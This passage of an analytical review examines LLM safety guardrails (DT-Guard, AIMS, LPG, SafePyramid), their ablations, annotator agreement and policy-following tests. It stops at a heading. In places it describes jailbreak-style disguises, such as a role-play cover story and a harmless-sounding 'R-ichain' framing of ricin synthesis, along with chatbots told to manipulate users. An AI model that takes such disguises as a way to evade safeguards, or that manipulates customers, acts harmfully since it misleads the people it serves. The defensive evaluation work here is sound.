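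| Training | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| No intent labels, no reasoning | 0.855 | 0.847 |
| Intent labels, no reasoning | 0.863 | 0.848 |
| Intent labels, reasoning on every sample | 0.831 | 0.824 |
| Intent labels, reasoning on a random half | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| Intent labels, reasoning on all borderline samples and half of the rest | 0.859 | 0.860 |
| As above, plus further training on failed samples | 0.865 | 0.863 |
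| As above, plus preference learning on unstable samples | 0.886 | 0.870 |

Reasoning on every sample made the model worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a format mismatch, since a model that has always reasoned before labelling must then label straight away. The better result with reasoning on half of the samples fits this explanation. The next row fits less well, because scores rose again with reasoning on all borderline samples and half of the rest, which is more than half overall. Which samples come with reasoning therefore seems to matter, as well as how many.

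Reasoning about borderline cases improved the score on responses more than any other step, raising it from 0.848 without reasoning to 0.860. It slightly lowered the score on prompts, where most of the overall gain came from preference learning.

None of the versions wrote out its reasoning during the test, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy DT-Guard loses by omitting it. Evidence from other guardrails is mixed. Na trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without reasoning, and let the reasoning version reason during the test too. Both versions had an average F1 of 0.814. When a reasoning guardrail reasoned again about the same inputs, its majority verdict changed on only about 5 per cent of them, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the reasoning began.

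*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports the opposite result for a larger model, with eight billion parameters, trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Writing out the reasoning helped, especially on harder tests such as one that contains harmless responses to alarming questions. Differences in model size, reasoning quality and choice of tests could each explain the disagreement. Na also expects reasoning to help where a policy has several conditions to work through, and a bank's rules on selling may well have several.

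Other developers have looked for a compromise. The guardrail in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) learns from written explanations and then compresses them into internal steps that produce no text. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes another Alibaba guardrail that also separates its risk assessment from the operator's policy. It gives its verdict in the first token and generates an explanation only on request. An auditor could therefore request an explanation for a blocked answer, whereas DT-Guard in its normal mode would provide only three labels.

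### How large the lead is

The finished DT-Guard scored 0.886 on prompts and 0.870 on responses. Qwen3Guard-8B, the strongest competing model on responses, has about twice as many parameters and scored 0.852 on prompts and 0.863 on responses.

Most of DT-Guard's lead on responses comes from one test set, Think, where it scored 0.884 and Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.842. Think consists of reasoning and answers from models that write out a chain of thought. On the other six sets, DT-Guard's average lead is about 0.002, and Qwen3Guard-8B scored higher on three of them.

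DT-Guard's lead on prompts is larger, but it may come from the settings used for Qwen3Guard. Like DT-Guard with its borderline label, Qwen3Guard can return a third label, "controversial", for texts whose safety depends on the context or the policy. It counts these texts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Liu and colleagues state that they used the better setting for each test set. They list 0.617 for Qwen3Guard-8B on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, and 0.685 on OpenAI's moderation set. But the loose-mode scores in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* are 0.828 and 0.813, and *YuFeng-XGuard* gives almost the same figures. With the technical report's two scores, Qwen3Guard-8B's average on prompts rises from 0.852 to 0.885, almost equal to DT-Guard's.

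This recalculation combines scores from different laboratories, and their test data may differ. On responses from SafeRLHF, a public collection of labelled conversations, the best published score for Qwen3Guard-8B is 0.705 in its developers' report, 0.820 in the DT-Guard comparison and 0.937 in *YuFeng-XGuard*. The three teams must have used different samples, labels or procedures to get such different scores for the same model. A lead of 0.007 is very small compared with these differences. Each team also found that its own model had the best average.

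Liu and colleagues credit DT-Guard's lead mainly to intent labels and training on hard cases. But the first version in their ablation, which had neither intent labels nor reasoning, already scored 0.855 on prompts, slightly above the score they report for Qwen3Guard-8B. The data, or how they measured Qwen3Guard-8B, may have contributed at least as much to the lead.

### Why the intent label did so little for responses

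Adding intent labels raised F1 from 0.855 to 0.863 on prompts and from 0.847 to 0.848 on responses. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain on prompts to the fact that similar requests can have different motives, but they don't explain why responses gained so little.

The definitions suggest an answer, though this is an inference that Liu and colleagues did not test. If Normal means a safe response and Risky an unsafe one, the intent label nearly determines the verdict. The last factor in the formula above is then close to 0 or 1 once i is known, except perhaps for borderline responses, so the label adds little information. On prompts, the label can carry information that the verdict lacks. A blunt harmful question and an attempt to trick the model may both be unsafe, but learning to tell them apart could help the model recognise disguised requests.

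DT-Guard could label the bank's answer about savings "Normal" and pass it, or "Risky" and flag it. Neither label means "presses the customer to buy", so if the model had missed the pressure, the intent label would not help it detect it.

There is another possible explanation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* notes that harm labels vary more between test sets for prompts than for responses. An additional label that slightly shifts the model's threshold for harm could therefore change its scores more on prompts than on responses, even if it adds no information about purpose.

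The results on individual test sets also call for caution. On prompts, more than half of the total gain comes from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where F1 rose from 0.947 to 0.995. HarmBench has 239 prompts, according to *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025), which lists the sizes of common test sets. If all of them are harmful and only misses lower the score, the rise means about 22 more were caught. On responses, five of the seven scores rose, but XSTest fell from 0.897 to 0.874. XSTest has 446 responses, and if no more than half of them are harmful, about a dozen changed verdicts would explain the fall.

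Without HarmBench, the average gain on prompts is 0.004, and without XSTest, the average gain on responses is 0.006. Leaving out both sets therefore makes the gain on responses larger than the gain on prompts. There is no good reason to leave out those two in particular, but a difference that depends on them is weak evidence that intent labels help prompts more than responses. The experiment does support the conclusion that the gain on responses was too small to be of practical use.

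Liu and colleagues report one score for each version, with no repeated training runs or confidence intervals. As a rough comparison, Na trained each model three times from different random starting points, and the average F1 had a standard deviation of up to 0.004. If DT-Guard varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.006. The gain of 0.008 on prompts could then easily be partly luck, and the gain on responses (0.0016 before rounding) would be indistinguishable from zero. Na used other models and a different average, so DT-Guard's true variation could be smaller or larger.

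### What a test with finer intents would need

A better test would use labels that describe what a response does, such as informing, recommending, warning, pressing someone to act or promoting a product covertly. Annotators would have to assign these labels without knowing the verdict or the policy, or they would start using "pressing" to mean "unsafe". Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, would show whether people can apply the labels consistently.

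The test would also need more than one policy. The bank's rules always prohibit pressing a customer to buy, so with that policy alone, the model could again determine the verdict from the label. A ticket seller might allow its assistant to urge people to book before a show sells out. If the same response violates one policy and complies with another, the model has to identify the purpose and then check the policy that applies.

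Researchers would then train four versions of one model on the same responses: one without intent labels, one with DT-Guard's coarse labels, one with the finer labels, and one with the finer labels shuffled. They would shuffle labels only among responses with the same verdict, so that the labels no longer described their responses. If the shuffled labels helped as much as the correct ones, information about purpose would not explain the improvement.

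The existing test sets would be of limited use because much of what they count as harmful, such as instructions for a crime, is visible in the content. A more demanding set would contain pairs of responses on the same topic with similar wording but different purposes. For example, two answers about the bank's fund might both mention a closing date, one because the fund really does close and the other to hurry the customer with an invented deadline.

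Finally, each version would need several training runs. Given Na's standard deviation of 0.004, a gain of 0.005 would need about six runs per version to reach two standard errors, and a gain as small as DT-Guard's 0.0016 would need about fifty.

Anyone running such a test would have to start almost from scratch. In early September 2026, the page for Liu and colleagues' paper on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, linked to no model or dataset. Ferrao and colleagues have intent descriptions written by people, but only for prompts.

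## AIMS and what human-written intent descriptions add

AIMS (Annotated Intents for Model Safety) is the source of those human descriptions. Ferrao and colleagues published it in June 2026 to test whether a classifier judges prompts better after learning to write down what the user wants. A classifier trained on AIMS describes the intent in a sentence, whereas DT-Guard picks one of three intent labels. Most of the experiments showed a benefit, but some of it came from better harm labels and some depended on which training run Ferrao and colleagues selected. All the results concern user intent in prompts.

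### Difficult prompts and one-sentence descriptions

The prompts come from WildGuardMix, a public collection already labelled for harm. Ferrao and colleagues trained three small classifiers on a tenth of it, ran them on the rest, and kept prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Seventy per cent of the chosen prompts have WildGuardMix's "adversarial" label, which means that they use the style of a jailbreak, whether or not the underlying request is harmful.

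Six university students annotated the prompts in October 2025, spending a median of 57 seconds on each. For every prompt, a student wrote one sentence about the user's goal and chose a harm label on a four-point scale, which Ferrao and colleagues later reduced to safe or harmful. Students had to base the sentence on the prompt alone, without guessing the user's motives or naming the jailbreak technique. In one prompt, the user casts the model as a sharpshooter called Raven in a dystopia, then asks how to hit targets in the video game PUBG. The student described only a request for tips on better aim in a video game.

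DT-Guard's "Attack" label marks prompts that use a trick. An AIMS description leaves out the trick and states the goal, so a prompt that reads like an attack can still get a harmless description. However, the same student wrote the description and labelled the prompt, so the description's wording may be biased towards the label they chose.

After 222 annotations were removed, mostly for prompts too confused or ambiguous to describe, 1,724 remained for 1,275 prompts. DT-Guard's training data is several hundred times larger.

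### How far the annotators agreed

Ferrao and colleagues had annotations from two or more students for 225 prompts, and Cohen's kappa on the safe-or-harmful label was 0.55. If the two labels were about equally common, the students agreed with one another on roughly 78 per cent of these prompts. They agreed with the original WildGuardMix labels, which they were replacing, only slightly less often, on 72.5 per cent of prompts.

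Still, there is some evidence that the new labels are better. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts with different annotations. Average F1 was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with the students' labels and their intent descriptions. The descriptions therefore added 0.011 in this comparison, half of the total improvement. DT-Guard gained a similar amount, 0.008, on prompts from its much coarser intent label.

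Agreement on the descriptions themselves is harder to measure, because similarity scores mostly reflect shared topic and wording. "Explain how to make an invented substance" and "explain how to make a substance like ricin" would probably score as fairly similar, although only the second mentions a poison. Ferrao and colleagues nonetheless take the gap between the human descriptions' mean similarity (0.62) and Llama-3.1-8B's (0.50) as a reason to pay for human ones.

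The scores also depend on the embedding model, which turns sentences into numbers. Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACTeen*, collected descriptions of what a speaker in a short scene was trying to achieve, and found mean similarities of 0.90 in Polish and 0.92 in English. They used different embedding models from AIMS, so their annotators may not have agreed more than the AIMS students did.

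A high average can hide differences between annotators' descriptions, as one example from AIMS shows. A mother criticises her son for wearing ripped jeans to school. One annotator wrote that she wants him to stop expressing himself through his clothes, and that she is belittling him. Another wrote that she wants him to take better care of his appearance. Under a rule against shaming people, these two descriptions would probably lead to different verdicts.

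### Four ways to train on the descriptions

Ferrao and colleagues used the descriptions in supervised fine-tuning, distillation, preference learning and reinforcement learning, and averaged F1 over five public test sets of prompts.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the human-written intent description and then the harm label. On validation data, Llama-3.1-8B trained this way reached an F1 of 0.750, compared with 0.668 when trained to produce only the label. Without fine-tuning, the model reached at most 0.687 when asked to reason before answering, so the improvement didn't come simply from writing more text. With so few training prompts, a sentence about each one probably teaches the model much more than a yes or no.

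In distillation, a large "teacher" model writes reasoning for a smaller "student" model to learn from. The teacher receives the prompt, the correct label and the human description, and writes reasoning that leads to the label and the description. In one control condition the teacher generates the description itself, and in another there is no description. The best student, Gemma-3-12B, scored 0.822, compared with 0.808 after supervised fine-tuning.

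Ferrao and colleagues repeated the distillation with twelve pairs of teacher and student. In nine pairs, at least one of the two description conditions beat training without a description, and in six, human-written descriptions did best. This is limited support for descriptions, because if all three conditions were equally good, chance would put one of the description conditions first in about eight pairs and the human-written one first in about four.

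In each preference pair, the better output is the human description with the correct label. The worse output comes from the fine-tuned model, which writes several alternative descriptions of a prompt and then gives the label that follows from each. Label-error DPO uses alternatives that lead to the wrong label. Intent-faithfulness DPO uses alternatives that lead to the right label but, according to an LLM judge, misrepresent what the user wants.

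| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.749 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on descriptions and labels | 0.792 |
| Label-error DPO, selected run | 0.812 |
| Label-error DPO, average of ten runs | 0.795 |
| Intent-faithfulness DPO, selected run | 0.809 |
| Intent-faithfulness DPO, average of ten runs | 0.786 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the label | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for label and intent | 0.836 |

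The benefit of preference learning depends heavily on which run is selected. Ferrao and colleagues generated ten pools of alternative descriptions and trained one model on each. The best label-error run improved on supervised fine-tuning by 0.020, but the average one by only 0.003. The average intent-faithfulness run was slightly worse than no preference learning.

Ferrao and colleagues chose the runs by their scores on separate validation data, which is fairer than choosing by test scores. But the validation data came from ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0, and two of the five test sets are other parts of those collections. Those two sets account for almost nine-tenths of the selected label-error run's gain. The gain on the other three averages about 0.004. An engineer who generated one new pool and trained on it should expect little improvement.

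### A reward with four factors

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its reasoning, a description of the user's intent and a label. Ferrao and colleagues compute the reward as a product:

$$R = R_{format} \times R_{label} \times R_{len} \times R_{intent}$$

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 for the required format with a clean ending, 0.5 or 0.1 for extra text, 0 if a program cannot read the output |
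| Label | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |
| Length | 1 if the description is between half and one and a half times as long as the human one, otherwise 0.5 |
| Intent | 1, 0.5 or 0.1 if an LLM judge calls the description a good, decent or bad match for the human one |

Since the factors multiply, a wrong label earns nothing, however good the description. A correct label with a bad description earns 0.1 at most.

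Ferrao and colleagues used GRPO to compare sixteen outputs per prompt. If the reward covers only format and label, and all sixteen outputs get both right, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With the intent factor, outputs with more faithful descriptions still receive a higher reward. This may explain part of the benefit, although Ferrao and colleagues did not test it.

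Average F1 rose from 0.818 with the label reward (95 per cent confidence interval 0.807 to 0.830) to 0.836 with the full reward (0.824 to 0.847), the best result in the study. The intervals overlap a little, but each average lies outside the other interval. GPT-5.4, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 0.815 without special training.

These intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't cover the variation between training runs. In the preference-learning experiments, that variation had a standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.013. If reinforcement learning varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.014 to 0.018, which equals or nearly equals the gain. When Ferrao and colleagues used the full reward but started from the fine-tuned model, the score was 0.826.

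The comparison also changes two things at once, because the label-only reward omits both the length and intent factors. In both versions the model writes a description before its label, so the gain of 0.018 measures the value of rewarding a faithful description rather than of writing one.

Nearly all of the gain comes from two test sets. F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and from 0.685 to 0.743 on ToxicChat. F1 fell on WildGuardTest and AEGIS 2.0. The extra reward therefore seems to have helped mainly with false alarms. The model also takes about 25 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 5 for the fine-tuned one, because it writes about 190 tokens instead of 18.

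### Wrong intent, and right intent with the wrong label

Ferrao and colleagues read through the errors of the fine-tuned model and found two ways in which it went wrong.

The model sometimes described a prompt's cover story as the user's intent. One prompt asks the model to imagine it is a chemistry professor and describe how to make "R-ichain", a hypothetical substance that resembles the poison ricin but is supposedly safe and legal. The fine-tuned model wrote that the user wanted the process for creating a hypothetical substance, and labelled the prompt safe. The label is reasonable given that description, so the error is in the description. After label-error DPO, the model mentioned the resemblance to ricin and labelled the prompt harmful.

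In other cases the model described the intent correctly and still gave the wrong label. A ToxicChat user asked a chatbot whether it was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities, a harmless question about its rules. The fine-tuned model described this as asking about such instructions and labelled it harmful. The model trained with the full reward wrote almost the same description and labelled it safe. A better description would not have prevented this error. The model's context still includes the prompt when it writes the label, so alarming words in the prompt can override the description.

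It is unclear how common the second kind of error is. The model trained with the full reward corrected 71 of the fine-tuned model's false alarms on ToxicChat. In six of these, the two models' descriptions had a word overlap above one half, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both descriptions. This count would miss paraphrases that share few words.

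A check of the bank's answer about savings could also fail when the model assigns the label. The model might write that the answer presses the customer to switch and still pass it, in which case the bank would need to improve the scoring rather than the descriptions.

The more common type of error depends on the prompts. On WildGuardTest, 69 per cent of the fine-tuned model's errors were harmful prompts that it labelled safe. On ToxicChat, a slight majority were harmless prompts that it labelled harmful.

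Depending on the test set, 66 to 73 per cent of the fine-tuned model's errors were corrected by at least one of the three later models (two trained with DPO, one with the full reward). But with only two possible labels, three independent random guesses would include a correct answer 87.5 per cent of the time. The analysis also covers only the fine-tuned model's errors, so it leaves out any new errors the later models made. The F1 scores are better evidence of an overall improvement.

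The models may be right in some of the remaining cases counted as errors. In one prompt, a self-described civil engineer asks for the safest way to "eradicate a massive, antique infrastructure" in a simulated world. The annotators labeled the prompt harmful. All the models described it as a request for a demolition guide and called it safe, and the prompt gives little reason to prefer the annotators' view.

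### How reliable the intent judge is

Gemma-3-27B was the judge that compared generated descriptions with human ones for both intent-faithfulness DPO and the reward. Its kappa on whether to reject a description was 0.480 with the domain expert but only 0.320 with the second person, compared with 0.597 between the two people.

According to counts derived from the precision and recall that Ferrao and colleagues report, Gemma rejected 50 descriptions in a sample of 100, and the expert disagreed with 14 of those rejections. The expert would also have rejected 12 of the 50 that Gemma kept. Intent-faithfulness DPO trains the model to avoid rejected descriptions, so by the expert's standard, more than a quarter of the descriptions it taught the model to avoid were acceptable. This may help to explain the poor average of the method's ten runs.

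The reward depends on distinguishing good matches from decent ones, because a good match earns twice as much. On the three-way choice between good, decent and bad, Gemma agreed with the expert on 64 per cent of the sample (kappa 0.429) and with the second person on 51 per cent (kappa 0.240). The two people agreed on 66 per cent. None of these descriptions came from the reinforcement learning, so the judge's reliability there is unknown.

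A model can learn to satisfy a consistent preference in its reward, whereas random errors partly cancel out over many outputs. In a pilot, Ferrao and colleagues found that stricter instructions led the judge to favour near-copies of the human wording, so they changed the instructions to have it accept paraphrases.

### Agreement about what a text is trying to do

Checking responses requires people to agree on the purpose of the text itself. In *Social Bias Frames*, an early large study of social media, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) had three crowd workers judge each of 44,671 posts. One question was whether the author seemed to intend to offend, with the answers "yes", "probably", "probably not" and "no". The workers had to judge the author's intent from the post alone, much as a reader has only the response to go on.

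Pairs of workers agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a post was intended to offend, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46. Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does, but it allows for more than two annotators. Agreement was only slightly higher on whether the post was offensive, at 76 per cent with an alpha of 0.51. The two answers can differ, as with a post complaining that the names of Korean artists are hard to pronounce, which counts as offensive but not as intended to offend.

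Sap and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 to predict the workers' answers. Its precision on intent to offend was 0.91 and its recall was 0.69. It was best at writing out what a post implied when the post and the implication shared words, and it found no implication in a complaint about films with all-female casts. Like the model that accepted the story about R-ichain, it tended to miss meanings the text left unstated.

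Later researchers asked similar questions about the output of language models. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had three models write conversations between a chatbot and a user. The instructions told the chatbot to use a particular manipulative tactic, to be persuasive or to be helpful. Three annotators labelled each conversation in a subset of 100. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.61 on whether the chatbot was manipulative and ranged from 0.17 to 0.59 on the individual tactics. A bank would therefore get more consistent labels by asking whether an answer manipulates the customer than by asking which tactic it uses.

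Across the whole collection, annotators found manipulation in 84 per cent of the conversations where the chatbot was told to manipulate, 75 per cent of those where it was told to persuade, and 10 per cent of those where it was told to be helpful. A company that sells through a chatbot may therefore regard "be persuasive" as a request for ordinary salesmanship, while most readers see manipulation in the result.

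Agreement also varies with the kind of purpose. *DarkBench* (2025), a test of manipulative design in chatbots, compares human labels of responses with those of three language models. Kappa was between 0.90 and 0.98 for harmful content, but between 0.44 and 0.49 for brand bias (favouring the developer's own products). Brand bias is the *DarkBench* category closest to the bank's case.

For *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled what each message did, such as validating a feeling or pushing back, in 300 exchanges with AI companions. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for users' and chatbots' messages combined. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with them about as well, at 0.70 and 0.59. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers looked for unhelpful patterns in a model's contributions to creative writing. Their mean kappa, using a version for several annotators,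 was 0.387. For sycophancy it was only 0.111, partly because they marked so many responses as sycophantic that chance agreement was high.

Graded scores are even less consistent. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated manipulation from 1 to 5 and gave the same rating to only 35 per cent of 17 conversations. Human ratings of whether the model pursued a hidden incentive averaged 4.54 when it had manipulative instructions and 1.42 when it did not, while an LLM judge's ratings averaged 2.17 and 1.17. The judge correctly rated the first group higher, but a guardrail that blocked only conversations it rated 3 or more would probably have missed many of the manipulative ones. *CogManip* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.459 between human and LLM scores for manipulation in 1,680 dialogues and presents it as strong evidence that the judge is reliable, but at that correlation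 the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human scores.

The wording of the task probably affects agreement too. Srivastav and colleagues found generally high agreement when they gave annotators the definition of one hidden intention and asked only whether a response showed it. Szczęsny and colleagues asked annotators to rate how openly a speaker's intention showed on a five-point scale, and kappa was 0.303. Agreement was even lower, with a kappa of 0.143, when they asked how serious the consequences of giving in would be.

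## Latent Policy Guardrail and SafePyramid, on scoring against a written policy

Judging whether a response complies requires the operator's policy as well as a correct description of the response's purpose, because policies differ and operators revise them. Retraining a guardrail after every revision would be slow, so many newer guardrails take the policy as input along with the text. This works only if the verdicts follow from the supplied rules, and recent tests show that they often don't.

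### When the verdict ignores the policy

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a simple test on existing models. They took texts that violated a policy, deleted only the violated rules and asked for a new verdict, which should now be "safe". DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained to follow supplied policies, gave that verdict for only 36 per cent of the texts. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half the size, gave it for 64 per cent, or 82 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. (Qwen3-4B seldom flags anything, which may inflate its figure.)

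The order of the rules also affected the verdicts, although it does not change what a policy permits. Shuffling the rules reduced DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on GuardSet-X, a collection of texts paired with policies, from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent. A bank's guardrail could therefore keep blocking the same answers after the bank relaxed its ban on pressure.

### Intent, rules and verdict in LPG

Li and colleagues built the Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) on Qwen3-4B to tie each verdict to a rule. Its reasoning has three stages.

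1. The intent stage represents what the user is really after, including any request hidden in a role-play or a hypothetical question.
2. The policy stage picks out the few rules that might apply and represents whether the conversation breaks them.
3. In the verdict stage, LPG writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated rules.

If rule 2 is the ban on pressure, LPG should ideally label the bank's savings answer "unsafe, policy 2". The intent stage would probably help little, because it concerns the user's intent and the customer only wants advice. LPG would have to detect the pressure in the policy stage.

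LPG generates text only for the verdict. At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Normally the model turns the hidden state into a token, which becomes the next input. In the intent and policy stages, LPG skips the token and uses a small network to convert the hidden state directly into the next input. The model repeats this four times for the intent and six times for the policy.

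To teach LPG what these ten steps should contain, Li and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write out the reasoning for about 40,000 examples and summarise each stage. Qwen3-32B received the correct verdict beforehand, so its reasoning always led to the right answer. Training then minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L = 2\,L_{verdict} + 10\,L_{imitation} + L_{reasoning} + 0.5\,L_{summary}$$

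| Loss | What it trains LPG to do |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Write the correct verdict and rule numbers |
| Imitation | Reach nearly the same hidden states as a model that has read the full written reasoning |
| Reasoning | Keep the ability to write the reasoning out |
| Summary | Store enough in the hidden steps of each stage to reproduce that stage's summary |

Imitation at the point where the verdict begins mattered most, and without it accuracy on GuardSet-X fell by nearly 20 points. The summary loss does the most to tie the first four steps to a stated intent, but an auditor can't read that intent because Li and colleagues discard the summary decoding components after training. The bank would learn which rule LPG flagged as broken, but not what intent it inferred for the customer. An operator could keep the decoding components, though nobody has shown that the decoded summaries would be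 accurate.

### Accuracy and speed

The main comparison used GuardSet-X and an altered version of DynaBench, DynaGuard's own test set. Li and colleagues shuffled the rules in some DynaBench policies and removed the violated rules from others. They don't report separate results for prompts and responses.

| Model | GuardSet-X accuracy | GuardSet-X F1 | Altered DynaBench accuracy | Altered DynaBench F1 | Average time per text |
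|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 0.969 | 72.2% | 0.588 | 0.75 s |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 0.797 | 71.8% | 0.566 | 1.30 s |
| DynaGuard-4B | 81.0% | 0.793 | 59.5% | 0.532 | 0.23 s |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning in writing | 77.3% | 0.741 | 65.0% | 0.551 | 8.38 s |
| GuardReasoner-8B, reasoning in writing | 63.2% | 0.225 | 57.7% | 0.278 | 4.02 s |

LPG is about eleven times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning and about five times as fast as GuardReasoner-8B. It is three times slower than DynaGuard-4B, which gives its verdict straight away.

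LPG's lead in accuracy comes almost entirely from GuardSet-X, and it had trained on 7,491 other examples from that collection. On the altered DynaBench, it was only 0.4 points ahead of DynaGuard-8B. On the original DynaBench, LPG was more accurate than DynaGuard-4B (73.9 against 71.8 per cent) but had a lower F1 (0.61 against 0.70), which means it missed more violations and raised fewer false alarms. On PolicyGuardBench, a test of web agents' actions that LPG had not trained on, its F1 of 0.779 was close to DynaGuard-4B's 0.770 and well below GPT-4o's 0.878.

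The hidden steps themselves seem to help. A version of LPG without them scored 68.1 per cent on the altered DynaBench, compared with 72.2 per cent for ten steps and 73.1 per cent for written reasoning, which took nearly five times as long. Ten steps kept about four-fifths of the benefit of written reasoning. Li and colleagues always changed the number of intent and policy steps together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the intent steps contribute.

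Li and colleagues also trained LPG mostly on short policies. They dropped every example longer than 800 tokens, counting its reasoning, but a company's policy may run to several pages and contain exceptions.

### SafePyramid, a test with 3,000 policies

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) test guardrails on longer policies. They object that DynaBench includes rules such as "Never use emojis", which have little to do with safety. Their test has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, on ten subjects such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the guardrail must list every rule the conversation violates.

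| Level | Contents of the policy | Average number of rules | Rules violated | Tokens, with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Independent rules, about half of them on the right topic but not triggered | 16.1 | 5.5 | 1,600 |
| L1 | The L0 rules, with exceptions that lift a rule and conditions that make it stricter | 28.7 | 6.3 | 2,800 |
| L2 | Similar rules rewritten in the terms of an invented regulatory framework | 33.0 | 6.8 | 4,300 |

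The frameworks at L2 are invented, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about subjects such as privacy law. In one framework, the model has to learn that "Deployment-Ready Material" covers code and database fields but not general descriptions of technology.

Grok-4.1 wrote the conversations. GPT-5.4 wrote the L0 policies, Gemini-3.1-Pro the L1 policies and Claude-Opus-4.6 the L2 policies. For each policy, the three models that hadn't written it decided by majority vote which rules the conversation violated. Experts then reviewed random samples, agreed with the models more than 90 per cent of the time, and removed the cases they disputed or found ambiguous.

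Even a small share of wrong labels matters when a guardrail has to get a whole list right. If 99 per cent of the labels were correct and errors fell at random, about 28 per cent of the L2 policies would contain a wrong label, and a perfect guardrail would be marked wrong on all of those. There is no human baseline to show how trained auditors would perform.

### One conversation and its rules

In one of the published conversations, the founder of a smart-home company asks how to store customers' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. The chatbot suggests cloud services and database fields, outlines some code, and repeatedly advises consulting a lawyer.

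Nine rules in the L0 policy apply to this conversation. Five of them depend on the user's purpose, and the chatbot breaks all five. One of these forbids code for storing recordings when the request is about storing them without consent. Three of the other four rules require a warning or a referral to a professional, and the chatbot complies with those. A check for disclaimers alone would have passed most of the conversation.

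At L1, an exception lifts the ban on database fields if the user says that a boss is pushing for them. The chatbot must then warn that such a claim needs independent legal verification. The chatbot said "Authority claims like that need verification" and advised consulting a professional, but the official answer marks the warning as missing, though a reader could reasonably disagree.

All 17 rules at L0 begin "Chatbot must not", and the exceptions and conditions added at L1 also set out what the chatbot must do, so violations occur in the chatbot's responses. But when a rule depends on purpose, it is the user's purpose and never the chatbot's, so a high score on such a policy wouldn't show that a guardrail can detect the bank's sales pressure. Zhang and colleagues classify rules by their role in the policy, so it is unclear what proportion of all 61,699 rules depend on purpose.

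### Scores and failures

Zhang and colleagues tested ten leading general-purpose models and five guardrails that accept custom policies. The table gives the share of cases in which a model listed exactly the right rules. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is OpenAI's open guardrail.

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.8% | 30.1% | 10.6% |
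| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok-4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores are for models available in June 2026, and newer ones may do better. They also exclude cases that a model refused to judge. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9 per cent of cases, and an operator would have to decide how to handle those.

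Requiring an exact list is a strict standard, and the scores fall partly because the lists get longer. Zhang and colleagues also report a disagreement rate, the number of wrongly listed and missed rules divided by the number of rules on either the model's list or the correct one. For GPT-5.5 it is 10.3 per cent at L0, 15.3 at L1 and 30.8 at L2. Given the average policy sizes, these rates imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged 3 to 4 per cent of individual rules at both L0 and L1, and 6 to 9 per cent at L2. Most of its drop in score from L0 to L1 could therefore come from the extra rules rather than from special difficulty with exceptions. Grok-4.3's error rate per rule, however, roughly doubled from L0 to L1, so the dependencies between rules probably did make the task harder for that model.

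Asking about one rule at a time, with the related exceptions and conditions already gathered, helped greatly at L1. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B rose from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent, which suggests that it could apply most rules one at a time but not a whole policy at once. The method needs a separate call for each rule, and in practice someone would first have to work out which rules belong together.

At L0, models often matched key words without checking who had said what. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had only reported or denied as one that it endorsed. In Austin's terms, GPT-5.5 read the words correctly but misidentified the act the chatbot performed with them. At L1, most models made the largest share of their errors on exceptions. They tended to apply an exception because one phrase fitted it, even when the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

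At L2, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a condition as violated instead of the rule the condition modifies. The answer then fails exact match, but a guardrail that only has to block the response would make the same decision either way.

More computation helped with the harder policies. On a score that tolerates a few errors, GPT-5.5 gained 14.5 points at L2 and 5.5 at L1 when it reasoned at length rather than briefly. On a smaller sample, Claude-Opus-4.7 improved from 33.3 to 41.1 per cent exact matches at L1 when it ran inside Claude Code, a program that lets it work through a task in steps. Either method may be too slow for a chat guardrail that checks every message.

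### A yes or no, a list of rules, or a score

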